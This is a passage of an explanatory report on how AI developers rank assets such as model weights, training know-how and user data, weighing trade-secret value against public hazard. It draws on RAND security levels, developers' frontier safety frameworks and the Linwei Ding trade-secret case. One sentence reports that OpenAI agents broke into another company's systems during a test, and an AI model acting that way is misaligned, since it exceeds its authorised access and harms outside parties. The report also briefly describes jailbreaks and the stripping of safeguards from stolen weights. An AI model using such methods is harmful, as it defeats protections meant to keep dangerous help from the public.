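# Commercial trade secrecy and public safety as reasons for classifying AI assets

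## What AI developers keep secret, and why

AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train artificial intelligence models, keep much of what they hold secret, as other technology firms do. An asset is anything a developer holds whose disclosure could harm the developer or others. Developers sort their assets into tiers and protect some tiers more heavily than others, mostly to keep rivals from gaining an advantage and to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them.

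Commercial secrecy and public safety do not always justify protecting the same assets. If the pricing plan for a product that goes on sale next month leaked, a competitor could undercut the launch and ruin it, but the leak could not hurt the public. The weights of an old model, which are the numbers it learned in training, are of little use to a rival with a better model. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so an attacker may still want them if the model is good enough to help with a break-in or a weapon.

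*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic tightened security around its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 to lower the risk of misuse, including work on chemical or nuclear weapons. Several other companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated. That is a good deal weaker than a finding that the models were dangerous. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4 with stronger models, which makes its weights worth less to a competitor but does not reduce what the model can do. Whether its abilities still matter for public safety depends on what an attacker could now get elsewhere.

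### The assets

Developers hold eight main kinds of asset.

- Weights and checkpoints: the learned numbers of a finished model, and the copies that a developer saves while training is still under way.
- Algorithmic insights: techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run.
- Source code: the programs that train models, run them for customers and make up the products around them.
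- Training data: the text, images and other material from which a model learns, some of it public and some from the developer's own services.
- Dangerous-capability test sets: tasks that show whether a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack.
- Findings made by models: results that may be sensitive in themselves, such as a flaw in widely used software that nobody had noticed.
- User data: what customers type, upload and receive back, together with their account records.
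- Business plans: prices, launch dates, contracts and products still in development.

The categories are less distinct than a list suggests. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), which identifies assets first and then the threats to them, lists many assets in the training stage alone. They include data, weights, the settings that govern how fast a model learns, the internal state of the training algorithm, the rules for when to stop training and the accuracy results. Some of these belong with the weights, and others are closer to know-how. The same training method can also exist in code, in a written document and in its inventors' memory, and a thief needs only one of the three.

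Test sets and findings are the least familiar entries, and a single test can involve both. In 2026 OpenAI suspected that its model Astra had seen a public set of hacking tasks in training, which would have made a high score meaningless. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company built a private set from more recent software flaws. While working through it, the model found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers. Until the maintainers fix such a flaw, knowing about it mainly helps people who want to exploit it.

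### What a protection tier does

A protection tier is a label that specifies who may see an asset and which safeguards protect it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, describes how a formal scheme could work in an AI company, with labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted". The criteria for assigning labels reflect both the competitive damage and the security risk of disclosure. The label determines who approves access requests, whether the material must be kept in special storage, and how closely the company logs its use. Software can enforce some of these rules. For example, if a file is tagged with its label, the operating system can block copying to a cloud folder that the company does not manage.

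In one worked example, an imaginary company has a training recipe that lets it reach a given level of ability with much less computing power than its competitors need. Dr Chen, a researcher on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data so that her team can decide what data to prioritise next. If the company has no separation between teams, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Nobody logs who has seen it, and an attacker who gets into any one of those employees' accounts can get the recipe.

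Suppose instead that the company shares research only with those who need it. Dr Chen's manager then asks the head of the recipe team, who sends a summary, since Dr Chen can choose data without knowing the recipe. Under formal labels, a member of the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because no such transfer has happened before. A stricter company requires two people to approve the request and puts a unique mark in each copy, so that it can trace a leak to the recipient. At the strictest company, Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe at all, and someone carries the summary by hand on removable media.

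She gets an answer every time, but the arrangements differ in how hard it is to get and in how much an intruder in her account would find. The company is fictional, and the scheme behind the example rests largely on the judgement of twenty specialists and a literature review. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not claim to have measured how many thefts each arrangement would prevent.

Labels also fit some assets better than others. Weights are files, so a developer can keep them on a few servers and control access. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose limiting how many people can reach the weights on their own authority, and having staff do their ordinary work through interfaces that the company can then harden. Anthropic's rules of May 2025 similarly required two people to authorise sensitive actions and capped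 the volume of data that could leave its systems. The cap works because weight files are very large and a thief must take a whole file. OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds encryption of checkpoints for GPT-6 Astra, the released version of its strongest model.

Even weights become harder to guard once a model has customers. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to scramble weights in a chip's memory, notes that developers run their models on rented chips and in shared data centres across many regions, and that the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. Training tends to happen on more uniform machines under tighter control.

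Insights are harder to protect than weights because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. RAND's experts noted that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend, calls for keeping weights on servers and off laptops. Ideas can't be confined that way, so the strict tiers for insights restrict people as well as files.

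A tier in this sense protects confidentiality. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that tampering threatens integrity and loss of access threatens availability, which are security goals separate from confidentiality.

### Why developers do not give everything the strictest tier

Protection costs money and slows research. In Dr Chen's case, it slows research because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and teams are kept separate to stop ideas from spreading. At the strictest level in RAND's scheme, researchers are not allowed to work remotely or travel freely, and might have to live on site.

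Milder measures also have drawbacks. In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which employees can discuss a project only with colleagues who have clearance for it. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the system had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but did not say by how much. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that stronger security for its research had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That statement is only a loose guide to the drawbacks of secrecy, because OpenAI had introduced those controls largely to contain its own models, after some of its agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

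The specialists whom RAND consulted disagreed sharply about the upper levels of its five-level security scale, in which each level is designed to withstand a stronger class of attacker. They generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be burdensome, but differed over whether a given company's secrets justified the burden. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to the company, and their framework allows different answers for different assets. A developer might hold its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. To choose a level, it needs some account of why the asset deserves protection.

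### Three rationales

One reason developers keep an asset secret is commercial: they would lose competitive advantage by disclosing it. Trade secret law addresses this concern by protecting information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

Under the safety rationale, a developer protects an asset because disclosure could lead to serious harm to the public. The developer's own losses are not a factor, so an asset can qualify even if no competitor would pay for it.

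Under the privacy rationale, a developer protects data because disclosure would harm the people the data describe. The law often limits the developer's choice about whether to disclose such data.

Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep the weights of a new model secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training a commercial model on the order of tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model without paying for the training. The paper also notes that some companies release their weights on purpose as a business strategy. Those companies have no commercial reason to keep the weights secret, so any remaining reason has to be safety.

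When developers protect AI assets for safety reasons, the level of protection depends on what a model can do. OpenAI states that its security measures "scale with the capabilities of our models", and in August 2026 it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls, including stronger protection for weights. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would count the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Some of these commitments are imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to harden its weights and code "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at specified dangerous tasks, and gives that developer no marks for quantifying the protection.

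In practice, commercial and safety reasons for secrecy mix, and outsiders cannot always tell which one is behind a policy. OpenAI's tenting policy restricted access to information about algorithms and new products. Drawing on the Financial Times, *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) linked the policy to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI accused of copying its models by training on their outputs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI denied responding to any specific incident. The reports point mainly to a commercial motive, but the same restrictions would also slow a thief with more harmful intentions.

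Anthropic is more open about having both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. It removed passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps to oversee the company can read the full text. Readers of the public version cannot tell from the company's note which reason explains each omission.

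Training data brings in the third rationale, privacy. A company that owns a large online service, as Meta owns Facebook and Google owns YouTube, may refuse to share data from it because competitors have nothing comparable. *Ensuring mutual privacy* adds that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation could be an obstacle to sharing even if the company had no commercial objection. Competition and privacy are then both reasons to keep the data secret, but the privacy reason would be just as strong if the company lost its commercial interest in the data.

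The reasons for secrecy can diverge like this because they concern harm to different people, of different severity and duration. If the pricing plan leaks, the developer loses part of the return on one product, and the prices would have become public anyway at launch. An insight may give an advantage for a few weeks or several years, depending on how soon someone else finds it. A leak of dangerous weights could harm or kill people outside the company, and the danger lasts until attackers can do as much without the weights. A customer's private conversation with a chatbot may be useless to both a rival and an attacker who wants a weapon, but its exposure can harm that customer long after the developer has withdrawn the product.

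## How trade secret law and competition rank an asset

Trade secret law gives the commercial rationale legal form, but it determines only whether an asset qualifies as a trade secret. A developer with two trade secrets cannot use it to decide which belongs in the stricter tier. That depends on what competitors would gain from each, which can change from month to month.

### The legal test

American law uses the same definition of a trade secret for lawsuits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and for criminal prosecutions. Section 1839(3) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021) covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including plans, compilations, methods, processes, programs and codes. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western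 United States, divides the rest of the definition into three elements.

The information must actually be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A technique that engineers at every large AI company use is therefore not a secret, even if the wider public has never heard of it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, takes a similar approach. According to a summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the people who normally deal with that kind of information must not know it "as a body" or in the precise way its parts fit together. This wording suits AI developers because a training recipe made entirely of published techniques can still be secret if no competitor knows which ones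 the developer combined, or in what proportions.

The information must also have economic value because it is secret. A list of customers with the price each one pays can qualify, since a competitor could use it to make them better offers. A public price list does not qualify, because its value does not come from secrecy. The American definition includes potential value, so a plan for a product can qualify before the product earns anything. The record of a failed experiment can also qualify. Although the developer earns nothing directly from knowing that a model design did not work, a competitor with that knowledge could avoid months of work on the same design.

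Finally, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, or "reasonable steps under the circumstances" in the European wording. Neither definition lists which measures are enough.

Neither definition names model weights, but weights fit both fairly easily. They are technical information in electronic form, competitors cannot work them out from public sources, and most developers of closed models keep them on guarded servers. The weights of an open-weight model fail the secrecy requirement because anyone may download them.

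Know-how is a harder case. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts that an employee memorised at work can be trade secrets, while the employee's personal skills are treated differently. A researcher who changes jobs takes both, and it is not obvious whether a well-trained sense of what will work in a training run counts as memorised fact or personal skill. Competitors can also hire such people lawfully. A federal judge has twice dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal code, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

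### How an asset loses protection

A trade secret loses its protection once it is published. If a thief posts it online, the owner can sue the thief but usually cannot stop the rest of the industry from using it. Disclosure compelled by a government can also end protection, which raises separate questions about compensation.

Article 3 of the European Union's trade secrets directive makes it lawful to acquire a secret through independent discovery or creation, and American law does not treat independent derivation as an improper means of acquiring one. If two AI companies arrive separately at the same training technique, neither has a claim against the other. Both can keep it as a trade secret, but each could lose that protection if the other made the technique public.

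Reverse engineering is also generally lawful. Article 3 allows a competitor to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is available to the public. This exposes a chip or a downloadable program more than a model offered over the internet, because customers of the online model see its answers but never its weights. They can still learn something from the answers, and developers often forbid customers by contract to train competing models on them. The law is unsettled on how far breaking such a contract turns otherwise lawful testing into misuse of a trade secret.

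### Why developers rely on trade secrets

A patent would stop a competitor from using a method even if the competitor had discovered it independently, which trade secret law does not do. But a patent requires the developer to disclose the method, and patent offices normally publish an application eighteen months after filing. In return, the developer gets about twenty years of protection, most of which would be useless for a training technique that may be out of date within one or two. American courts are also reluctant to uphold patents on mathematical methods run on ordinary computers. Even with a valid patent, a developer would struggle to find out whether a competitor was using the method, since training takes place on the competitor's own machines.

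Copyright protects source code as written, but a competitor can read about the method and write its own program. Whether copyright covers weights is doubtful, because American law requires a human author and no person chooses the billions of numbers that a training run produces.

A trade secret needs no application, has no expiry date, and can cover code, weights and methods. Developers can use different forms of protection for different assets. Google, for example, holds patents on some of its AI chip technology and keeps other details confidential, and a defendant later based an argument on that mixture.

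### The commercial loss

For ranking trade secrets against each other, a developer needs a quantity. Call it C, the profit the owner expects to lose if the asset is disclosed now:

C = (expected future profit if the asset stays secret) − (expected future profit if it is disclosed today)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a training technique earns its owner an extra $10 million a month for as long as no competitor has it, and that the owner expects competitors to find it in twelve months. Ignoring interest, C is $120 million. After nine months, the technique works as well as before, but C is only $30 million because three months of advantage remain. If a university group then publishes the technique, C falls to zero.

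C therefore depends on the owner's position in a market, and the owner can only estimate it because competitors keep their own research secret. A developer may be guarding a technique that some competitors already use. If it thinks there is an even chance that all its serious competitors have the technique, it should halve its estimate of C. C can also rise, for example when the owner finds a new use for an old method. It can be negative, as when a company releases weights to attract users because it expects to earn more by disclosing them.

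The time an asset would save a competitor is a better guide to C than what the asset cost to create, because an expensive experiment may produce nothing a competitor wants and a cheap one may produce a very valuable idea. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit described how people holding thousands of stolen Comet files delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP's new product lines in nine days. That speed explains why Comet sued, though the dispute is not over because the court ordered a new trial over a problem with a jury instruction.

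Trade secrets can differ greatly in C even though the law gives them the same status. A customer list and the weights of a company's best model may both qualify, but C may be thousands of times larger for the weights. When C reaches zero, the asset has usually stopped being a trade secret as well, because its secrecy no longer gives it value.

### Why the law encourages labels, and how little it requires

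In court, a trade secret owner has to prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Companies therefore have a reason to collect evidence of their precautions before any theft, and labels are among the easiest evidence to create. A "confidential" label shows that the owner regarded the file as secret and that an employee who copied it had notice. If a company labels nothing, a defendant can argue that nobody could have known which files were secret.

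The same incentive can make labels less useful for security. Marking too many files does a company little harm in court, while leaving an important one unmarked may lose it the case, so lawyers will tend to advise marking generously. If most of a company's files have the same label, the security team can no longer use it to decide which ones to guard most closely.

The standard is also low compared with what security specialists recommend for the most valuable AI assets. Courts ask whether the owner acted as a careful business would in its circumstances, so an owner can meet the standard even if a thief succeeded. RAND's scale instead rates security by who could still get in. A company can satisfy a jury with badges, passwords and confidentiality agreements that would hardly slow a national intelligence service.

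### The Ding case

In the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a jury considered Google's protective measures. Google hired Ding in 2019 as a software engineer on the platform that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), from May 2022 to May 2023 he copied the contents of confidential files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

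Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gave the total as 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages. The trial concerned 105 of them, which prosecutors sorted into seven categories of trade secret. These covered the design of Google's own AI chips and the machines around them, its systems for the graphics chips it buys from another company, the software that makes the chips in each system work together, and a custom network card. The files described how to build and run the computers on which Google trains its models, and the seven categories did not include model weights.

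While Ding was still at Google, a Beijing start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. In November he circulated a document there with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category. For theft, they had to prove that he meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, under section 1831 of the U.S. Code, they had to prove that he intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents. The maximum sentence is ten years for each count of theft and fifteen for each count of espionage.

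Much of the defence concerned the three elements. In closing arguments reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made some of the information public. He said of the company's labelling, "No one seemed to know what the system was." Prosecutors had alleged in the indictment that only employees whose work required it could reach the secrets. They also listed Google's security measures, which included guards, badge readers, two-factor login, software that monitored outgoing data, confidentiality agreements and regular training.

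The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Jurors do not give reasons, but to convict they had to accept that Google's measures were reasonable, even though the defence had made inconsistent labels one of its main arguments.

Google's measures were much less effective at stopping him. In early December 2023 the company detected a new upload by Ding from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered the earlier uploads only at the end of the month, nineteen months after the first, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days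 when he was in China. Google had an alert for logins and badge scans in different places, but prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether it had gone off. Ding was one engineer with legitimate access and a note-taking application, and a state could recruit an engineer in the same position and give him better tools.

After the trial, the timing of the evidence posed a problem for the espionage counts. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that the statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, but he still needed evidence of what Ding intended when he took the files. Ding applied to a Shanghai talent programme, one of the prosecution's main links to the Chinese state, in late 2023, months after the main uploads had ended. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer that December, but Chhabria doubted that moving material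 Ding had already stolen could be a second theft.

In June 2026 the judge let the theft verdicts stand, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage, finding no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

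On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* adds that the sentence included two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Federal sentencing guidelines base the range for theft largely on the victim's loss, so the low range suggests that the court did not attribute a large loss to the crime. That would fit the defence's claim that Ding never used, transferred or sold the files. C measures what the owner would lose through disclosure, and the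 government had proved a theft without proving that a competitor ever received the secrets.

Ding's sentence was shorter than the eighteen months that Anthony Levandowski, a former Uber executive, received for stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project. According to the Department of Justice, the judge in Levandowski's case called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the government is appealing his espionage acquittal.

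Neither offence required proof that the files were dangerous. Prosecutors argued instead that the files gave a competitive advantage, telling the jury that they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to build. Officials spoke of national security when they announced the verdict, but the only public interest in the charges was the link to a foreign government. The same theft charge could cover a chip design, a marketing plan or instructions for attacking a power grid if the owner kept them secret and profited from doing so, but it could not cover a dangerous document whose secrecy had no economic value.

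One US sanctions law covers harm beyond the owner's loss. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 applies to significant thefts that threaten national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, according to the National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker that had bought secret software exploits from a former manager at an American defence contractor. In October the State Department used wording similar to the act's when it sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Because the act covers threats to the economy as well as to security, the government can sanction the beneficiaries of a purely commercial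 theft if the theft is large enough.

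## How the risk of public harm ranks an asset

C counts only what the owner would lose. If a thief used a stolen model to shut down a hospital network, patients could die while the developer lost a few customers. To rank its assets by danger, a developer needs a second quantity, the hazard H, which adds up what each possible attacker could do with the asset:

H = sum over attackers of [chance that the attacker obtains and uses the asset × (harm the attacker could do with it − harm the attacker could do without it)]

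Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is good at breaking into computer networks and that two attackers want its weights. A criminal gang has a 5% chance of stealing and using them within a year. It could do $400 million of damage with the model and $100 million without it, so it contributes 5% of $300 million, or $15 million, to the hazard H. A foreign intelligence agency has a 20% chance, but its hackers are skilled enough to do $950 million of damage without the model and could do $1 billion with it. The agency contributes 20% of $50 million, or $10 million, which brings H to $25 million. The gang accounts for more of the hazard, even though the agency is four times as likely to succeed, because the model would add more to the damage the gang could do.

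The model's price and sales appear nowhere in this sum. A pricing plan therefore has an H near zero.

The chance of theft depends on how well the developer guards the asset, so a developer that guards its weights closely might calculate a low H and wrongly conclude that they need little protection. It can avoid this mistake by calculating H for every asset under the same ordinary protection, then estimating how much a stricter tier would reduce it.

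### What raises or lowers the hazard

For weights, H depends first on what the model can do for a particular kind of attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, distinguishes two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known weapons, which mostly adds to what individuals and small groups could do. A model at the higher level could stand in for the few hundred specialists in the world who can develop new weapons. This matters most for a team that has millions of dollars and good scientists but lacks a leading expert.

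A developer also has to estimate what the model can do without its safeguards. The public version usually refuses dangerous requests, and the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights faces none of these restrictions. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in 2024 that attackers can remove a model's safeguards with a little more training, which takes far less skill and computing power than building a model, and can then share the altered version. A test in which the public product refuses every request therefore does not show how dangerous stolen weights would be.

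Some attackers can get past the safeguards without stealing anything, by finding a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that tricks the product into answering. The easier that is, the less theft adds to the risk. Anthropic used this argument in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard had to stop. The weapons danger it had in mind required large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause that. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly changed the risk. The argument works if the thief keeps the weights, but an employee who posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model. The company could not withdraw the posted file, whereas it can patch a jailbreak.

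According to RAND's 2024 study, an attacker who has a model's weights also needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure fixed before training, which the attacker might infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. But large models usually run in commercial data centres, so an amateur working alone might struggle to use a stolen copy.

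Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers including suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. One case involved a network of fake dating apps, and another a surveillance system for identifying dissidents. The attackers misused Anthropic's services but had not stolen its weights. Only one case, which involved illicit copying through a model's outputs, used the company's Fable or Mythos-class models, which are among its most capable. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they help identify which types of attackers to include in a risk estimate, but not how common each type is.

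H falls when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose someone publishes a free model almost as good at break-ins as the one in the example. Without the stolen weights, the gang could now do $380 million of damage and the agency $990 million, so the weights would add only $20 million and $10 million. The gang contributes 5% of its $20 million to H and the agency 20% of its $10 million, so H drops from $25 million to $3 million, even though the stolen model is as capable as before. If the developer publishes the weights itself, H for its own copies is zero, which is why RAND left open-weight models out of its study. A competitor's closed model lowers H only if attackers can get useful help from it.

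Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish serious software flaws found by models 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, down from 90, for reports sent from January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that other models are increasingly likely to find the same bug, so keeping it secret for months protects nobody for long. But if a maintainer hasn't fixed a flaw by the deadline, publication reveals it to attackers whose own models had not found it. Anthropic therefore plans to agree on longer timetables for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

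Finally, nobody can undo a leak. A website can take down a set of weights, but people who have downloaded them can go on sharing them. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which deliberately released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. H therefore has to include the harm in every year until attackers could do as much without the asset. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a separate rule on how long a developer must go on protecting a model.

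### The marginal-hazard test

The subtraction inside H gives the marginal hazard: the harm that disclosure would add beyond what attackers could already do. NTIA made a version of it the basis of its 2024 report on open weights. President Biden had ordered the report in 2023, asking about the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of "dual-use foundation models", the order's name for large general-purpose models that could threaten security. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

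- Publishing the weights makes the risk greater than it would be if the developer kept the weights and sold access to the model.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- The risk comes from future releases, over and above what people can do with weights that are already public.

Most of those who sent comments to NTIA accepted the method, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Commenters still disagreed about the risks. GitHub argued that the evidence did not justify government restrictions, and Databricks wanted developers to be free to publish even the most advanced models. NTIA recommended against restrictions for the time being and proposed that the government monitor the risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

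NTIA acknowledged that it had little evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so their results show what attackers can do now but reveal little about what the next release would add. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after the model has been released.

A developer choosing a protection tier can ask the same questions about a theft, except that a theft may give the weights to only one attacker, while a public release makes them available to any attacker. The thief might publish the weights, so it is prudent to plan for a public release.

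The test has a weakness when many developers apply it in turn. If each year somebody publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each release looks acceptable because it adds little risk, but after ten years the public faces a danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

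Since then Anthropic has formally added the comparison with competitors to its rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's scaling policy, in 2023, set out the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. These rules make the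 yearly creep easier to see, but they still allow the company to go ahead.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained a similar clause. The company could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledged the change.

### RAND's five security levels

A developer can use H to decide which attackers to worry about, and RAND's scale to choose protection against them. RAND defined five classes of attack by the people, time and money behind them, then set a security level for each.

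| Level | Attack that the level should stop | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
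| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The classes lie on a continuum. States can also mount low-budget attacks, so a developer at SL2 would stop some state operations but not others. For SL5, RAND asks only that the developer could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. RAND puts insiders at SL3, the level that should stop an engineer such as Linwei Ding.

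In the invented example, reaching SL3 would remove most of the gang's $15 million from H but leave much of the agency's $10 million. The developer would need SL4 to reduce the agency's share. Once the free model appeared, that share would be only $2 million, and the developer might decide that SL4 was no longer worth its cost.

RAND did not specify which models need which level, because it considered the assessment of large-scale risk from models to be at an early stage. It suggested that developers might apply strong measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody had yet assessed. The 2024 levels concern the theft of weights, and RAND's later study of algorithmic insights uses the same five levels.

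### How developers' frameworks choose a level

Several developers have published frameworks that base a model's required security on what it can do, not on its revenue or training cost.

In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic lists capability thresholds and the protection it thinks the whole industry should have at each one. For a model that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it asks for precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights. For a model that could replace leading experts in developing new weapons, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It recommends the same for a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that was dramatically speeding up AI progress.

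Anthropic recommends SL4 but says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. At the higher weapons threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it already has. It does promise to delay development if it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate AI research. At the automation threshold, it also recommends that developers guard against their own employees, including the chief executive, which goes well beyond the attackers it planned for in 2025.

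The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied its thresholds to RAND's scale more directly. It recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack, and roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. The lower level for a weapons model makes sense if its main danger comes from ordinary users, and if the attackers who would gain most from an automated researcher are states.

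OpenAI's April 2025 framework rated a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A High model needed adequate security before release, and a Critical model needed protection during development. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI declared in September that Astra had reached that threshold.

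The frameworks give less attention to assets other than weights. Google DeepMind's security levels concern the theft of weights. Anthropic's supporting documents cover more. Its security plans of October 2024, which it called non-binding, included clearance levels for staff who handle training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings that control how a model learns), monitoring of access to "high value IP", and fake weights as bait for intruders. In its safety roadmap of October 2026, Anthropic aims to harden its systems against attempts to compromise model training as well as weights, and has added goals for the physical security of its data centres. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's proposals to governments, names training infrastructure as a target for state attackers.

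Most of these additions have both a commercial and a safety explanation. Hyperparameters are useful to a competitor, and Anthropic does not link them to any particular danger. But if someone tampered with training, the public could end up using a model with hidden faults, even though the developer had lost no secret.

### How secure the leading developers are

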